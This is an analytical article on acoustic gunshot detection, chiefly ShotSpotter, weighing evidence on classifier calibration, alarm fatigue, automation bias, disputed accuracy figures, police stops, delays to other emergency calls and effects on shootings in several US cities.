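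The meaning of a score can also differ between classes. *Living Together, Singing Together* tests BirdNET, a program that recognises bird calls, on tropical wrens. A score of 0.603 was needed for a 90% chance of a correct identification for one species, but only 0.428 for another. A single threshold for gunshots, screams and breaking glass could likewise be strict for one sound and lax for another.

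The same score can also mean different things at different sites. In *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025) tested four programs on eight sets of field recordings. The program best at ranking sounds was overconfident overall, while two others gave scores that were too low on every set. For one of those two, the average gap between its scores and how often it was right ranged from about 1 to 22 percentage points across the sets.

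Operators can correct the scores without retraining the network. In Platt scaling, one of the methods that Schwinger and colleagues tried, the network's raw output *z* becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z/T+c)}}$$

where *T* stretches or compresses the range of scores and *c* shifts them all up or down. The team fitted both numbers for each species on the first ten minutes of labelled audio from each set, and nearly every program improved on nearly every set. Fitting them on recordings from elsewhere sometimes made the scores much worse. A city would struggle to copy the local method, because ten minutes of street audio will seldom contain a gunshot and often nobody can establish whether a bang was one. And while calibration makes the cost rule usable, it does not make a classifier any better at telling gunshots from fireworks.

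### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many useless alarms may respond more slowly to later ones or stop responding, a reaction known as alarm fatigue. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, looked for this effect in a children's hospital. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which the equipment sounded 5,070 alarms. Physicians reviewed the footage and judged that, of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward had not called for treatment or a consultation.

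The team then measured how long nurses took to reach a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room. It grouped these alarms by how many needless alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
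| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The response times are estimates from a statistical model, and the difference between the two higher groups could be due to chance. Bonafide and colleagues could not adjust for workload, so some nurses may have responded slowly because they were busy. Most of the needless alarms in intensive care were accurate readings that required no action, so even correct alerts can wear people out.

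A slow response to an alarm can reflect judgment rather than carelessness. In a later study by the same group, only 50 of 11,745 alarms called for action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes to respond to others. They were evidently sorting alarms by how serious each was likely to be. Police officers can do the same only if alerts differ in a way that reflects the danger. If all alerts look alike, lowering the threshold may catch more gunshots but slow the response to all of them.

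### Deference to the label

People can also trust a machine too much. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) associates distrust with frequent false alarms, and complacency with reliable automation and operators doing several tasks at once. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. In a gunshot detection system, it could lead a reviewer to forward an alert for a firework because the software had labelled it a gunshot.

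Reviewers of gunshot alerts have to decide within seconds. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such time pressure on pathologists and their colleagues in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic tests.

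On average, the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth. But in 38 of 560 judgements (7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after wrong advice, while good advice corrected 29 errors. The 7% understates the danger of a wrong label, because the 560 judgements include all the cases where the AI was right. Some experts, though, might have changed their minds on a second look even without advice. Nineteen of these reversals happened with the countdown and 19 without it, but the countdown seemed to make them worse, as their average error rose from 19 to 28 percentage points.

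Other experiments found far stronger deference. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence was weakest where experts did tasks from their own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work.

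None of these studies tested people who listen for gunshots, so the size of the effect in that job is unknown, but even a modest one would matter. If the reviewer in the hypothetical city passed on 20% of the false alerts instead of 10%, precision before any domain shift would fall from 47% to 31%.

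## How accurate gunshot detection is

The hypothetical city had a known number of gunshots. In a real city, police who follow up an alert often find nothing to show whether anyone fired a gun. The figures quoted for ShotSpotter's accuracy range from 8% to 97%, mainly because critics and the company count these alerts in opposite ways.

### How a bang becomes an alert

ShotSpotter locates a bang from the differences in its arrival time at several sensors. According to Calhoun and colleagues, the company typically installs 2 to 12 sensors per square kilometre, with more where buildings are dense or the background is loud. Echoes arrive late and could distort the calculation, so the software searches for the largest set of arrival times that fit a single source and ignores the rest. This usually excludes echoes, because each sensor receives them from different walls. The method works only if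 more sensors detect the shot than the minimum needed to calculate a location. Wind can cause some sensors to miss the shot, because sound travelling against it bends upwards and may pass over them.

The classifier then labels the sound, and a human reviewer accepts or overrules the label. Over eleven months of 2021, reviewers rejected 94% of the Chicago sounds that the software had labelled as gunfire (648,332 of 691,392), according to a letter to city councillors that Max cites. He concludes that either the software is highly inaccurate or the reviewers are wrongly overruling it.

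But the rejection rate would also be high if the developers had set the software to let doubtful sounds through. In a reply to critics, the company, then still called ShotSpotter, describes the classifier as a noise filter and says that only human reviewers send alerts. The 94% is therefore not an error rate for the whole system, but it does show how much depends on people who judge a short clip within seconds. If all their rejections were right but they also accepted 2% of the sounds that were not gunfire, about 13,000 of the 43,060 sounds they accepted, or nearly a third, would be false alarms.

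The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, found that alerts in June 2023 went out an average of 43 seconds after the sound, within the company's target of 60 seconds. The first officers arrived 3 minutes and 50 seconds after the alert.

### What officers found in New York

By June 2023, New York had paid $45.4 million for ShotSpotter, which has more than 2,000 sensors in the city. The comptroller, who audits city agencies, used police department records to examine how many alerts led police to a shooting. An alert was confirmed if officers found a gun, ballistic evidence, video, a witness or a victim or made an arrest at the scene, or if somebody called 911 to report a shooting. It was unfounded if the sound had another cause, such as firecrackers. All other alerts were unconfirmed.

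| Alerts in June 2023 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

Precision depends almost entirely on the unconfirmed alerts. If *u* is the share of them that were real gunshots, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{122 + 771u}{940}$$

If none of the unconfirmed alerts were real, precision was 13%, and if all of them were, it was 95%. Excluding them gives 122 out of 169, or 72%, but this figure also assumes something the records don't support, that the unconfirmed alerts were real as often as the rest. For even half of all the alerts to be real, 348 of the unconfirmed ones would have to be gunshots that left nothing for officers to find.

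The true figure could also be below 13%. Of the 122 confirmed alerts, 89 came with a 911 call, and a caller, like a classifier, can mistake a firework for a gun.

June 2023 was not unusual. In each of the eight months the auditors sampled from 2022 and 2023, police had confirmed between 8 and 20% of the alerts as shootings. Across those months, 7,262 alerts had no confirmed shooting, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Officers spent about 427 hours on such alerts in June 2023 alone.

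The police department objected that its records show only what officers found on their first visit. Detectives follow up most alerts and may later obtain video or find a witness. The objection is reasonable, but nobody can say how much it matters because the department does not record whether unconfirmed alerts are later confirmed. The New York City Comptroller recommended that the department collect and publish better data before renewing the contract. The department answered that people unfamiliar with the data could misread them.

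### A score that false alarms can raise

New York's contract sets a performance target of 90%, and ShotSpotter has usually met it. The formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{published}}{\text{published}+\text{missed}+\text{false negatives}}$$

Published incidents are the alerts the company sent to the police. Missed incidents are confirmed outdoor shootings that the sensors did not detect. False negatives are shootings that the sensors detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed. The contract leaves out indoor shots, guns with silencers and the smallest calibres.

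The score would equal recall if every alert were real and the police learned of every shot the system missed. In practice, an alert counts in the company's favour even if officers find nothing, so false alarms raise the score. A missed shot counts against the company only if the police confirm it.

In Manhattan in February 2022, the company published 105 alerts, and police knew of 25 missed incidents and 5 false negatives. The score was 105 / 135, or 78%. If the company had sent 100 more alerts that were all false, the score would have risen to 205 / 235, or 87%, although the system would not have detected any more gunshots. With 165 false alerts, the score would have reached the 90% target. If half of the 105 published alerts were false, the system caught about 64% of the shootings that it or the police detected.

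If ShotSpotter's score falls short in at least two months of a quarter in any borough, New York gets a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. For Manhattan, this is $23,173, according to SoundThinking's letter replying to the audit (2024). Since a missed shot can cost the company money and a false alarm cannot, the formula rewards a low threshold. There is no evidence that the company has lowered its threshold for this reason. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), which replies to a police reform group, rejects as "absolutely false" the charge that the company bears no contractual liability for false alerts. The company may have such liability under other contracts, but New York's formula does not include false alerts.

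Chicago may soon have to choose its own formula. Its council voted 43 to 7 on 18 November to have a gunshot detection contract finalised within 30 days, after the city had gone two years without the technology, according to SoundThinking's *Gunshot Detection Technology*.

### Missed gunshots in Manhattan and Durham

In Manhattan in 2022, police knew of 213 shootings for which ShotSpotter had sent no alert. The sensors missed 156. They picked up the other 57, but the software or a reviewer dismissed the sound. The score was below 90% in eight of the twelve months, and in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022.

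The company blamed noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem, and said it had moved and replaced sensors there. This explanation fits the 156 undetected shots better than the 57 dismissed ones, though echo and noise can also distort a gunshot until it no longer sounds like one. From January to June 2023, the score was above 90% in all five boroughs. Either fewer misses or more alerts of any kind could have produced that result, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

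The Manhattan figures include only the missed shots that police heard about in some other way. A fairer test of recall takes a list of known shootings and counts how many produced an alert. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, from the Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University's law school, did this for a one-year pilot in North Carolina that ended in December 2023. ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26 of 52 serious incidents, while people called 911 about 50 of them. With so few incidents, chance could put the measured recall about 14 points too high or too low, but even a recall of about 64% would be far below 90%.

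The comparison somewhat favors callers, because people are more likely to phone when someone is hurt. ShotSpotter more than doubled the number of gunshot notifications in the pilot area. Some of the additional notifications were probably for real shots that nobody reported, but the evaluation could not establish how many.

### Where the 97% comes from

After the New York audit, a company spokesperson repeated that ShotSpotter is 97% accurate across all its police customers. The figure is calculated from errors that those customers report. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, describes the method. When a police department reports a possible error, the company investigates and decides whether there was one. Errors include false alarms, missed shots and alerts more than 25 metres from the true location. Edgeworth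 checked that the company's monthly summaries matched its underlying data and then repeated the calculation.

For 2022 it put accuracy at 97.63%, and customers reported 0.36% of alerts as false. The company calls the second figure its false positive rate, but it is a share of alerts, not the false alarm rate *F* in the earlier formula for precision.

The calculation treats an alert as correct unless the police complain about it. Max argues that a lack of complaints doesn't show that an alert was correct. His best example is Chicago, where police found no evidence of a gun crime after 37,274 of 41,830 alerts (89%) in 2020 and part of 2021. Yet in response to a subpoena, the company listed only 27 notices from 2020 in which the city had asked it to reclassify a sound. Max accepts that 89% is not an error rate, since real gunfire can leave no trace, but the figures show that many doubtful alerts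 can pass without a complaint.

New York police records also suggest that officers recognise many false alarms that never enter the company's figures. Police judged 5% of the alerts in June 2023 to be unfounded, about 14 times the share of false alerts that Edgeworth reported for all customers in 2022. However, one month in one city may be unrepresentative, especially just before the 4 July fireworks.

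Edgeworth tested whether departments that rarely report errors distort the result. In one test, it removed the departments that reported least. In another, it assumed that they had reported as often as the department at the tenth percentile. Accuracy fell by less than 1% each time. However, the tenth percentile is itself a low rate of reporting, and neither test can detect the problem if nearly all departments fail to report unconfirmed alerts because they have no proof either way.

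SoundThinking argues that shooters leave little evidence. Besides revolvers and casings that shooters pick up, the company mentions in its letter to the comptroller casings that stay in the car when someone fires from inside it. It also says that victims may leave before officers arrive, witnesses often refuse to cooperate, and police have little access to private cameras at night. According to Max's article, the three gun models most common in Chicago crimes are all semi-automatic pistols, which eject a casing after every shot. Revolvers can therefore explain only a small part of the missing evidence in Chicago, though people can still collect the casings or fire from a car.

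The letter also links to recordings of alerts that New York police never confirmed. SoundThinking says even an untrained listener can tell they are gunshots. If so, some unconfirmed alerts were triggered by real gunfire, but the recordings can't show how many because the company chose them.

SoundThinking adds that 75 to 80% of shots fired in New York go unreported to 911, citing a 2018 police report. Edgeworth cites a higher estimate of 88%, from a Brookings Institution study that used ShotSpotter data. Such estimates can be circular, because if researchers assume that every ShotSpotter alert is a real shot, they count each false alarm that nobody phoned about as an unreported shooting.

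The company is right that someone may have fired a gun even if no evidence is found, so the 13% figure may understate ShotSpotter's accuracy. The 97% figure may likewise overstate it, because a lack of complaints does not prove that an alert was correct.

### Alerts with and without a caller in Fayetteville

Researchers can learn more about unconfirmed alerts by comparing them with alerts that a person corroborated. *Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, 2025) provides the data for this comparison. Fayetteville, North Carolina, had asked Gettleman and Kendall's centre at Duke to study the system's first 18 months in three zones of about one square mile each. Police there must search the area after every ShotSpotter alert and record what they find.

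| What police found or recorded | 204 alerts with a 911 call | 771 alerts without one |
|---|---|---|
| Any confirmation | 67.2% | 23.7% |
| Shell casings | 52.5% | 16.5% |
| Property damage | 22.1% | 1.4% |
| A witness | 28.4% | 7.4% |
| A victim | 12.3% | 0.5% |

Gettleman and Kendall counted an alert as confirmed if any of about twenty fields in the police records contained evidence, such as a casing, an arrest or a case number. By this generous standard, police confirmed 320 of the 975 alerts, or 33%. The evaluation's conclusion puts the figure at no more than about 24%, but that fits only the alerts without a 911 call.

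Casing recovery rates give a rough estimate of how many alerts without a call were real. If every alert with a call was a real shooting, police find casings after 52.5% of the real shootings that someone calls in. If they find casings equally often after real shootings that nobody calls in, the 16.5% recovery rate for alerts without a call means that about 31% of those alerts were real.

This estimate is probably too low. People are more likely to phone about several shots than about one, and several shots leave more casings. Among the alerts without a call, police found casings after 22.6% of those for multiple gunshots and 11.3% of those for a single shot. But some callers may also have been wrong, which would make the estimate too high. The true precision remains uncertain, but for it to be near 97%, police would have to find casings only about a third as often after real shootings that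 nobody phoned about as after those that somebody did.

The labels on the alerts also raise doubts about accuracy. According to AP, the company asks reviewers in one document whether there is "100% certainty of gunfire" in their minds. But 117 of Fayetteville's alerts were labelled only "probable gunfire", and police found casings after 7.5% of those that came without a call.

Human callers were not clearly more reliable than ShotSpotter. Police opened an incident report after 18.0% of 911 calls alone, 17.8% of ShotSpotter alerts alone and 49.1% of alerts that came with a call. But the shares were 5.8%, 1.5% and 13.2% when counting only reports that match an entry in the city's list of crimes against persons. Part of that difference may again reflect people's greater readiness to phone when someone is hurt. In Durham, 91% of the 825 alerts without a related 911 call led to no crime report,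 according to Axios' *How ShotSpotter did in Durham during its one-year pilot* (2024).

Gettleman and Kendall decline to give an accuracy figure because their data cannot separate false alarms from gunshots that left no trace. They suggest that police short of time could give lower priority to single shots and "probable gunfire" when nobody has called. SoundThinking's *Evaluation of Duke Law Study on Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* presents the results as confirmation that the system brings faster and more precise responses. ABC11's *City of Fayetteville to continue using ShotSpotter program* (2025) reports that the city council voted 8 to 2 to extend the contract for a year.

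### Tests with known gunshots

Only a controlled test avoids the problem of missing evidence, because the testers know what made each sound. Calhoun and colleagues describe one that Pittsburgh police carried out in December 2018. At each of nine places, officers fired three handguns of different calibres into a bullet trap. They fired three single shots and three bursts of three with each gun, for a total of 162 tests and 324 shots. ShotSpotter detected all 162 tests and placed 96.9% of them within 25 metres of the gun.

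This is good evidence that the system can detect and locate ordinary pistol fire in a neighbourhood of low houses. However, conditions were favourable, with hardly any wind and 7.5 to 12.4 sensors per square kilometre around the firing positions, towards the upper end of the usual range. Max objects that the shooting took place on playing fields and in car parks. That is true of five of the nine positions, but three were road intersections and one was an overpass, and several were next to large buildings that produced loud echoes.

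Results in criminal cases have sometimes been much worse. Max lists a murder case in Rochester, New York, in which ShotSpotter placed the gunfire a mile and a half from where it happened, and two others with errors of about 1,400 and 130 feet. These cases are known because lawyers examined them, so they cannot show how common such errors are.

A larger gap in the Pittsburgh test is that nobody set off fireworks or made any other sound that the system might mistake for a gunshot. The test therefore measured recall and location, but not precision. A system that sent an alert for every loud bang would have done just as well at detection. Two earlier live-fire tests, from 1997 and 2006, did not measure false alarms either, and they took place before the company moved the review of sounds from local police to its own staff in 2011.

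Max compares this record with what forensic scientists expect of a new method. Developers should test it under varied conditions, including different distances, building densities and noise levels. Each installation needs its own tests, because results from one city may not hold in another. Independent engineers should check the software, and large studies should measure how often the human examiners are wrong. Max thinks SoundThinking has attempted only the tests under varied conditions, and that it did those inadequately.

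The company says it has published results from validation testing, and the Pittsburgh paper supports this. Calhoun and colleagues also write that the company routinely tests its networks before police start to use them. But according to Max, its chief executive told Chicago councillors in 2021 that the company did not formally validate installed systems and did not need to after so many years in business. The two statements are compatible if the routine tests check only that a new network detects and locates gunfire.

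The lack of published tests of ShotSpotter's reviewers is the most serious gap, because they make the final decision on every alert. Fingerprint examiners, who used to say their identifications were certain, made a false match about once in 645 comparisons when a study tested 169 of them on prints of known origin. A similar study of ShotSpotter's reviewers would need only recordings of known gunshots, fireworks, nail guns and backfiring cars.

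Testers have already done something similar for a whole system, in a trial of a rival product called SECURES in two Virginia cities. Agencies independent of the developer fired guns and set off firecrackers to count both misses and false alarms. They also looked at alerts from everyday use. In their 2011 report, which Max cites, they concluded that the system was "essentially useless to law enforcement" around New Year's Eve and in early July.

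## What follows when police and courts act on an alert

Officers have to respond to an alert before anyone knows whether it was correct. In Chicago, which used ShotSpotter until September 2024, police rules gave an alert the same priority as a gun crime in progress and warned officers that the shooter might still be there. An alert gives only a place, a time and some details of the shots, without the description of a person or car that a 911 caller can often provide, so officers may suspect anyone they find nearby.

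### Stops and searches in Chicago

For *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the Chicago Office of Inspector General compared 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 with police reports of investigatory stops, in which officers briefly detain someone on suspicion. For 1,056 of the alerts (2.1%), officers had recorded at least one stop under the same event number. They stopped 1,740 people in all, with up to seven stopped after a single alert.

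| What happened during the stops | Alerts | Share of the 1,056 |
|---|---|---|
| Officers patted someone down | 825 | 78% |
| Officers made a search | 342 | 32% |
| Officers arrested someone | 244 | 23% |
| Officers recovered a gun | 152 | 14% |

The number of alerts followed by a pat-down was more than five times the number followed by a gun recovery. The inspector general did not report the same figures for 911 calls, so it is unclear whether alerts lead to more fruitless searches than calls do.

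The true number of stops is higher, because another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter without a matching event number. Auditors read 72 of these and found 13 that described a response to a specific alert. In ten of the 72, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area to justify the stop or what they did during it. If the sample was typical, officers made about 250 more stops because of specific alerts, and about 190 stops were based or conducted partly on how often alerts occurred in the area.

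Police in the United States may stop a person if they have "reasonable suspicion", which requires more than a hunch but less than the evidence needed for an arrest. The Supreme Court has held that presence in a high-crime area is not enough by itself but can count alongside other facts. If officers judge an area by its gunshot alerts rather than its confirmed shootings, false alarms make it easier for them to justify stopping people who live there.

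The inspector general reproduced stop reports from encounters with different outcomes. Officers on their way to one alert stopped a speeding car nearby and found a loaded pistol under the driver's seat. After an alert for a single shot, officers saw a man walk out from the side of a building and patted down his bulging pockets. They found a can of beer and a pipe, and arrested him over a small amount of crack cocaine. In a third case, officers were not responding to a particular alert. A man swore at their passing patrol, and they cited the many alerts in the area to explain why they thought a heavy object in his pocket was a gun. He had no weapon, and they let him go.

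Serious harm can also follow a correct alert. VerBruggen's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, a review published by the conservative Manhattan Institute in October 2025, recounts the death of 13-year-old Adam Toledo. At about 2:30 one morning in March 2021, ShotSpotter and a 911 caller both reported gunfire in Chicago. Officers arrived within minutes and chased Toledo into an alley, where he threw a gun behind a fence and raised his hands. An officer shot him less than a second after he was last holding the gun. VerBruggen points out that the technology supplies information, but police decide how to respond. Officers might have gone there even without the alert because of the 911 call.

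### Delays to other emergency calls

Officers who are searching for shell casings cannot answer another call. Chicago installed ShotSpotter in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018, and this gradual rollout let researchers estimate the cost to other callers. Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, used a method called difference-in-differences. In its simplest form, with *t* as the average response time, it gives

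$$\text{effect} = (t_{\text{with, after}} - t_{\text{with, before}}) - (t_{\text{without, after}} - t_{\text{without, before}})$$

where "with" and "without" refer to districts that did and did not get the system. Subtracting the second change removes whatever slowed or sped up the police everywhere. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and their response times showed little sign of drifting apart before installation.

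Chicago police were answering around 70 alerts a day. Each alert took about 20 minutes on the scene and usually involved three or more officers, for a total of roughly 75 officer hours a day. For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%. In a 2024 draft, Topper and Ferrazares estimated that for the most urgent calls, officers were dispatched about one minute later and arrived about two minutes later.

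Officers arrived 17% later on days when fewer of them than usual were on duty, and 8% later on days when more were. The delay reached nearly three minutes on the evening shift but was close to zero on the day shift, which had far fewer alerts. This pattern is good evidence that the alerts caused the delays, since a general decline in policing would probably have slowed the day shift too.

The estimates have weaknesses. Officers had not logged their arrival for about 45% of calls. Chicago was also opening new district control rooms around the same time, although adjusting for them changed the estimates little. When Topper and Ferrazares compared only districts that eventually got ShotSpotter, the estimated delays were still positive but too imprecise to rule out chance.

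VerBruggen calculates that 75 hours a day is only about 12 minutes a month for each Chicago officer. But a monthly average across the whole force doesn't show how busy some nights are, and a dispatcher needs an officer who is free at that moment in that district. The burden may be lighter elsewhere. In Durham's pilot, alerts added only about 2% to the calls in their priority class citywide.

A University of Chicago analysis found that police reached the most serious 911 calls about four minutes faster after Chicago switched the system off. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that the analysis left out gunshot calls and ignored the seasons. Leaving out gunshot calls makes sense if the aim is to measure delays to other emergencies. The seasonal objection is stronger, because the shutdown came at the end of summer. The four-minute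 difference is also twice the delay that Topper and Ferrazares attributed to installation, so something else probably contributed.

### Faster arrival, victims and evidence

Police usually reach the scene sooner after an alert than after a call about gunfire. VerBruggen gives figures for Chicago and Indianapolis, and Michigan Advance's *As Detroit weighs renewal, ShotSpotter data raises cost-benefit questions* (2026) gives medians for Detroit.

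| Minutes until police arrive | After an alert | After a 911 call about gunfire |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2024 | 12 | 14.5 |
| Indianapolis, 2022 | 6.3 | 13 |
| Detroit | 6.9 | 7.6 |

Detroit's averages, by contrast, were longer for alerts (39 minutes) than for calls (12 minutes), because some alerts went unanswered for a very long time. Officers may put off responding to alerts that they suspect are false. In Durham, the median time from alert to arrival was 5.5 minutes, according to Duke Law's *ShotSpotter Evaluation* (2024).

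Alerts also give officers a more exact location. Piza found in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* that police in Chicago and Kansas City stopped more often and closer to the reported gunfire after alerts than after 911 calls. Police also recovered more guns in the covered areas than they would have without the technology.

Police who arrive quickly can save a life. In a Durham case that VerBruggen describes, officers arrived less than four minutes after a shooting and stopped a victim's severe bleeding, and the victim survived. The first alert came only 47 seconds before a 911 call, though the alert's more exact location may have saved further time.

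Alerts may help most when nobody calls 911. VerBruggen divided alerts in Chicago police data from January to September 2024 into those with a 911 call and those without. The figures are approximate, except for the victim counts.

| Chicago, 2024 | Alerts with a 911 call | Alerts without one |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 8,000 | 25,000 |
| Cases in which officers aided a gunshot victim | 152 | 8 |
| Firearms recovered | 400 | 100 |
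| Arrests | 400 | 100 |
| Shell casings recovered | 27,000 | 6,000 |

Officers aided a victim after about one in 50 alerts with a call and one in 3,000 without. The eight cases without a call may still have mattered enormously to the people involved. A local news site, CWB Chicago, has since counted 55 incidents in areas ShotSpotter used to cover in which police found people shot although nobody had reported gunfire, or callers had given a wrong or vague location. ShotSpotter would presumably have missed some of these. In Detroit, a mother told the city council that the system had saved her seven-year-old son, as WXYZ's *City council approves extending ShotSpotter contract in Detroit through March 2027* reports.

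The 6,000 casings are a more certain benefit. A national database can link casings fired from the same gun, so a casing from a street where nobody was hurt may help detectives investigate a shooting elsewhere.

SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit's Gunshot Detection Debate* argues that a comparison with 911 response times misses the point, because without an alert police never respond to unreported gunfire. It says about 90% of gunfire in Detroit goes unreported. But the city's police chief writes in the Detroit Free Press (*Detroit police chief ShotSpotter belongs in our strategy*, 2026) that only 24.5% of alerts in 2025 came without a 911 call. These figures are hard to reconcile if most alerts are real. The company's argument holds with either figure, but it applies to far fewer shootings if the chief's is right.

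### Fewer calls and conflicting counts in Detroit

Residents may phone the police less often once they know that microphones are in place. Kinsman, Ramjee, Wong and colleagues studied this in *Causal Analysis of an Acoustic Gunshot Detection System* (2026), using Detroit records from February 2018 to November 2022. Two of them, Ramjee and Wong (2026), report that 911 calls about gunshots fell by 47% in the areas that got ShotSpotter in 2021, then returned to their earlier level after about a year. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, a brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School against renewing the contract, cites a fall of 42.1% from the same paper. The researchers found no measurable change in response times or in arrests for homicides and non-fatal shootings.

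Fewer calls make the alerts less useful, because a caller can describe what happened or tell the dispatcher that it was only fireworks. If the sensors miss a shot and nobody calls because everyone relies on the sensors, no officer comes.

In a second Detroit study, *The Trade-Offs of Gunshot Detection Technology*, Davis and colleagues found that ShotSpotter increased gunshot-related calls for service by 322%. Detroit's public call records include ShotSpotter alerts, so the increase probably consists mostly of alerts rather than calls from residents, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the first study. Davis and colleagues also found no significant change in police travel time or in the share of cases solved.

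The number of arrests is harder to establish. Ramjee and Wong's team obtained police records of 5,853 alerts from the first deployment, only two of which had led to an arrest. The department claimed 64 arrests in the first nine months, according to WDET's *Tracked and Traced*. Later figures also conflict with one another.

| Period | Source | Count |
|---|---|---|
| First deployment, to November 2022 | Police records that the researchers obtained | 2 alerts with an arrest |
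| First nine months, 2021 | Police department | 64 arrests |
| 2024 | SoundThinking | 373 arrests |
| 2025 | Police chief, in March 2026 | 256 arrests |
| 2025 | Police chief, in May 2026 | 78 arrests |

The department may count arrests that detectives made later with the help of an alert, while the records include only what officers entered for the alert itself. That could explain the gap between 2 and 64 arrests, but not why the same chief gave two different totals for the same year. With roughly 24,000 alerts in two or three years, even the highest count is fewer than five arrests per 100 alerts.

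The "firearm" entry in Detroit's records may include other ballistic evidence. The records list at least one recovered firearm for 798 alerts, or 13.6%. That is closer to the 12% of alerts after which Detroit officers found shell casings in 2024 and 2025 than to Chicago's firearm recovery rate. Chicago police recovered about 500 firearms after 33,000 alerts in 2024, or 1.5%. The Detroit department's own count for the first nine months was just over 200 firearms, plus casings from 683 locations.

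### Effects on shootings

Most studies have found no measurable reduction in shootings, but many could not have detected a small one. Doucette and colleagues (2021) ran a quasi-experiment, comparing 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 without assigning the technology at random. They found no significant effect on gun homicides or on arrests for murder and weapons offences, according to a summary by the Chicago Office of Inspector General. However, ShotSpotter usually covers only part of a city. If the covered area had a fifth of a county's gun homicides and the system prevented a tenth of those, the county's total would fall by 2%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

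Studies of smaller areas avoid this problem. *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) compared covered police districts with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other areas chosen to match each district's earlier record. It did not find that the system reduced gun violence. For the Kansas City study, VerBruggen cites a range from 23% fewer to 30% more fatal shootings, which is too wide to show whether the system had a small effect in either direction.

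Some findings are positive. Mares and Buettner found 24% fewer assaults and homicides in the covered area of Winston-Salem, North Carolina. Mares and another colleague had earlier found no significant reduction in St. Louis. Davis and colleagues estimated that violent crime in Detroit fell by 6.5% and nonviolent crime rose by 8.5%, but the two estimates are equally uncertain and neither meets the usual 5% standard for ruling out chance. The Detroit police chief credits the system with helping to cut shootings on the city's east side by 56% between 2022 and 2025, but his comparison has no control area, and shootings were falling across Detroit and the country.

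VerBruggen argues that even an effect too small to measure could justify ShotSpotter's cost. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at almost $14 million, more than Chicago paid for ShotSpotter in a year. One relatively precise study estimated the effect in each of 14 Chicago districts at between 0.7 fewer and 2.5 more fatal shootings, or between about 10 fewer and 35 more across all 14. Preventing 10 deaths would be worth around $140 million, far more than the $33 million price of the city's first three-year contract. But the range also includes an increase in deaths, and his calculation leaves out any harm to people whose 911 calls had to wait.

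### Which neighbourhoods get the false alarms

False alarms come only from neighbourhoods with sensors. Suppose 1,000 fireworks go off in each of two neighbourhoods, and the system mistakes 1% of the fireworks it detects for gunfire. If only one neighbourhood has sensors, false alarms send police there ten times and never to the other. In Chicago, two of the 22 police districts, with roughly 200,000 residents between them, had 11,903 alerts over 17 months, or about 23 a day.

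VerBruggen quotes a 2024 *Wired* analysis of the leaked locations of more than 25,000 ShotSpotter sensors, which found that nearly 70% of people living in a census block group with a sensor were Black or Latino. He replies that gun violence is just as unevenly distributed. Black Americans died in gun homicides at 13 times the rate of white Americans from 2018 to 2023, and his maps of Chicago, New York and Miami show sensors largely where shootings were concentrated. New York's comptroller also found that the sensors were generally in the areas with the most confirmed shootings.

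Saying that sensors go where shootings happen is a good answer to the charge that police choose neighbourhoods by race, but residents of those neighbourhoods still bear the false alarms. Spreading the same sensors evenly across a city would produce more false alarms for each real gunshot, because precision rises with the base rate of gunfire. The fairest way to reduce the burden is therefore to lower the false alarm rate and change how officers treat people after an unconfirmed alert.

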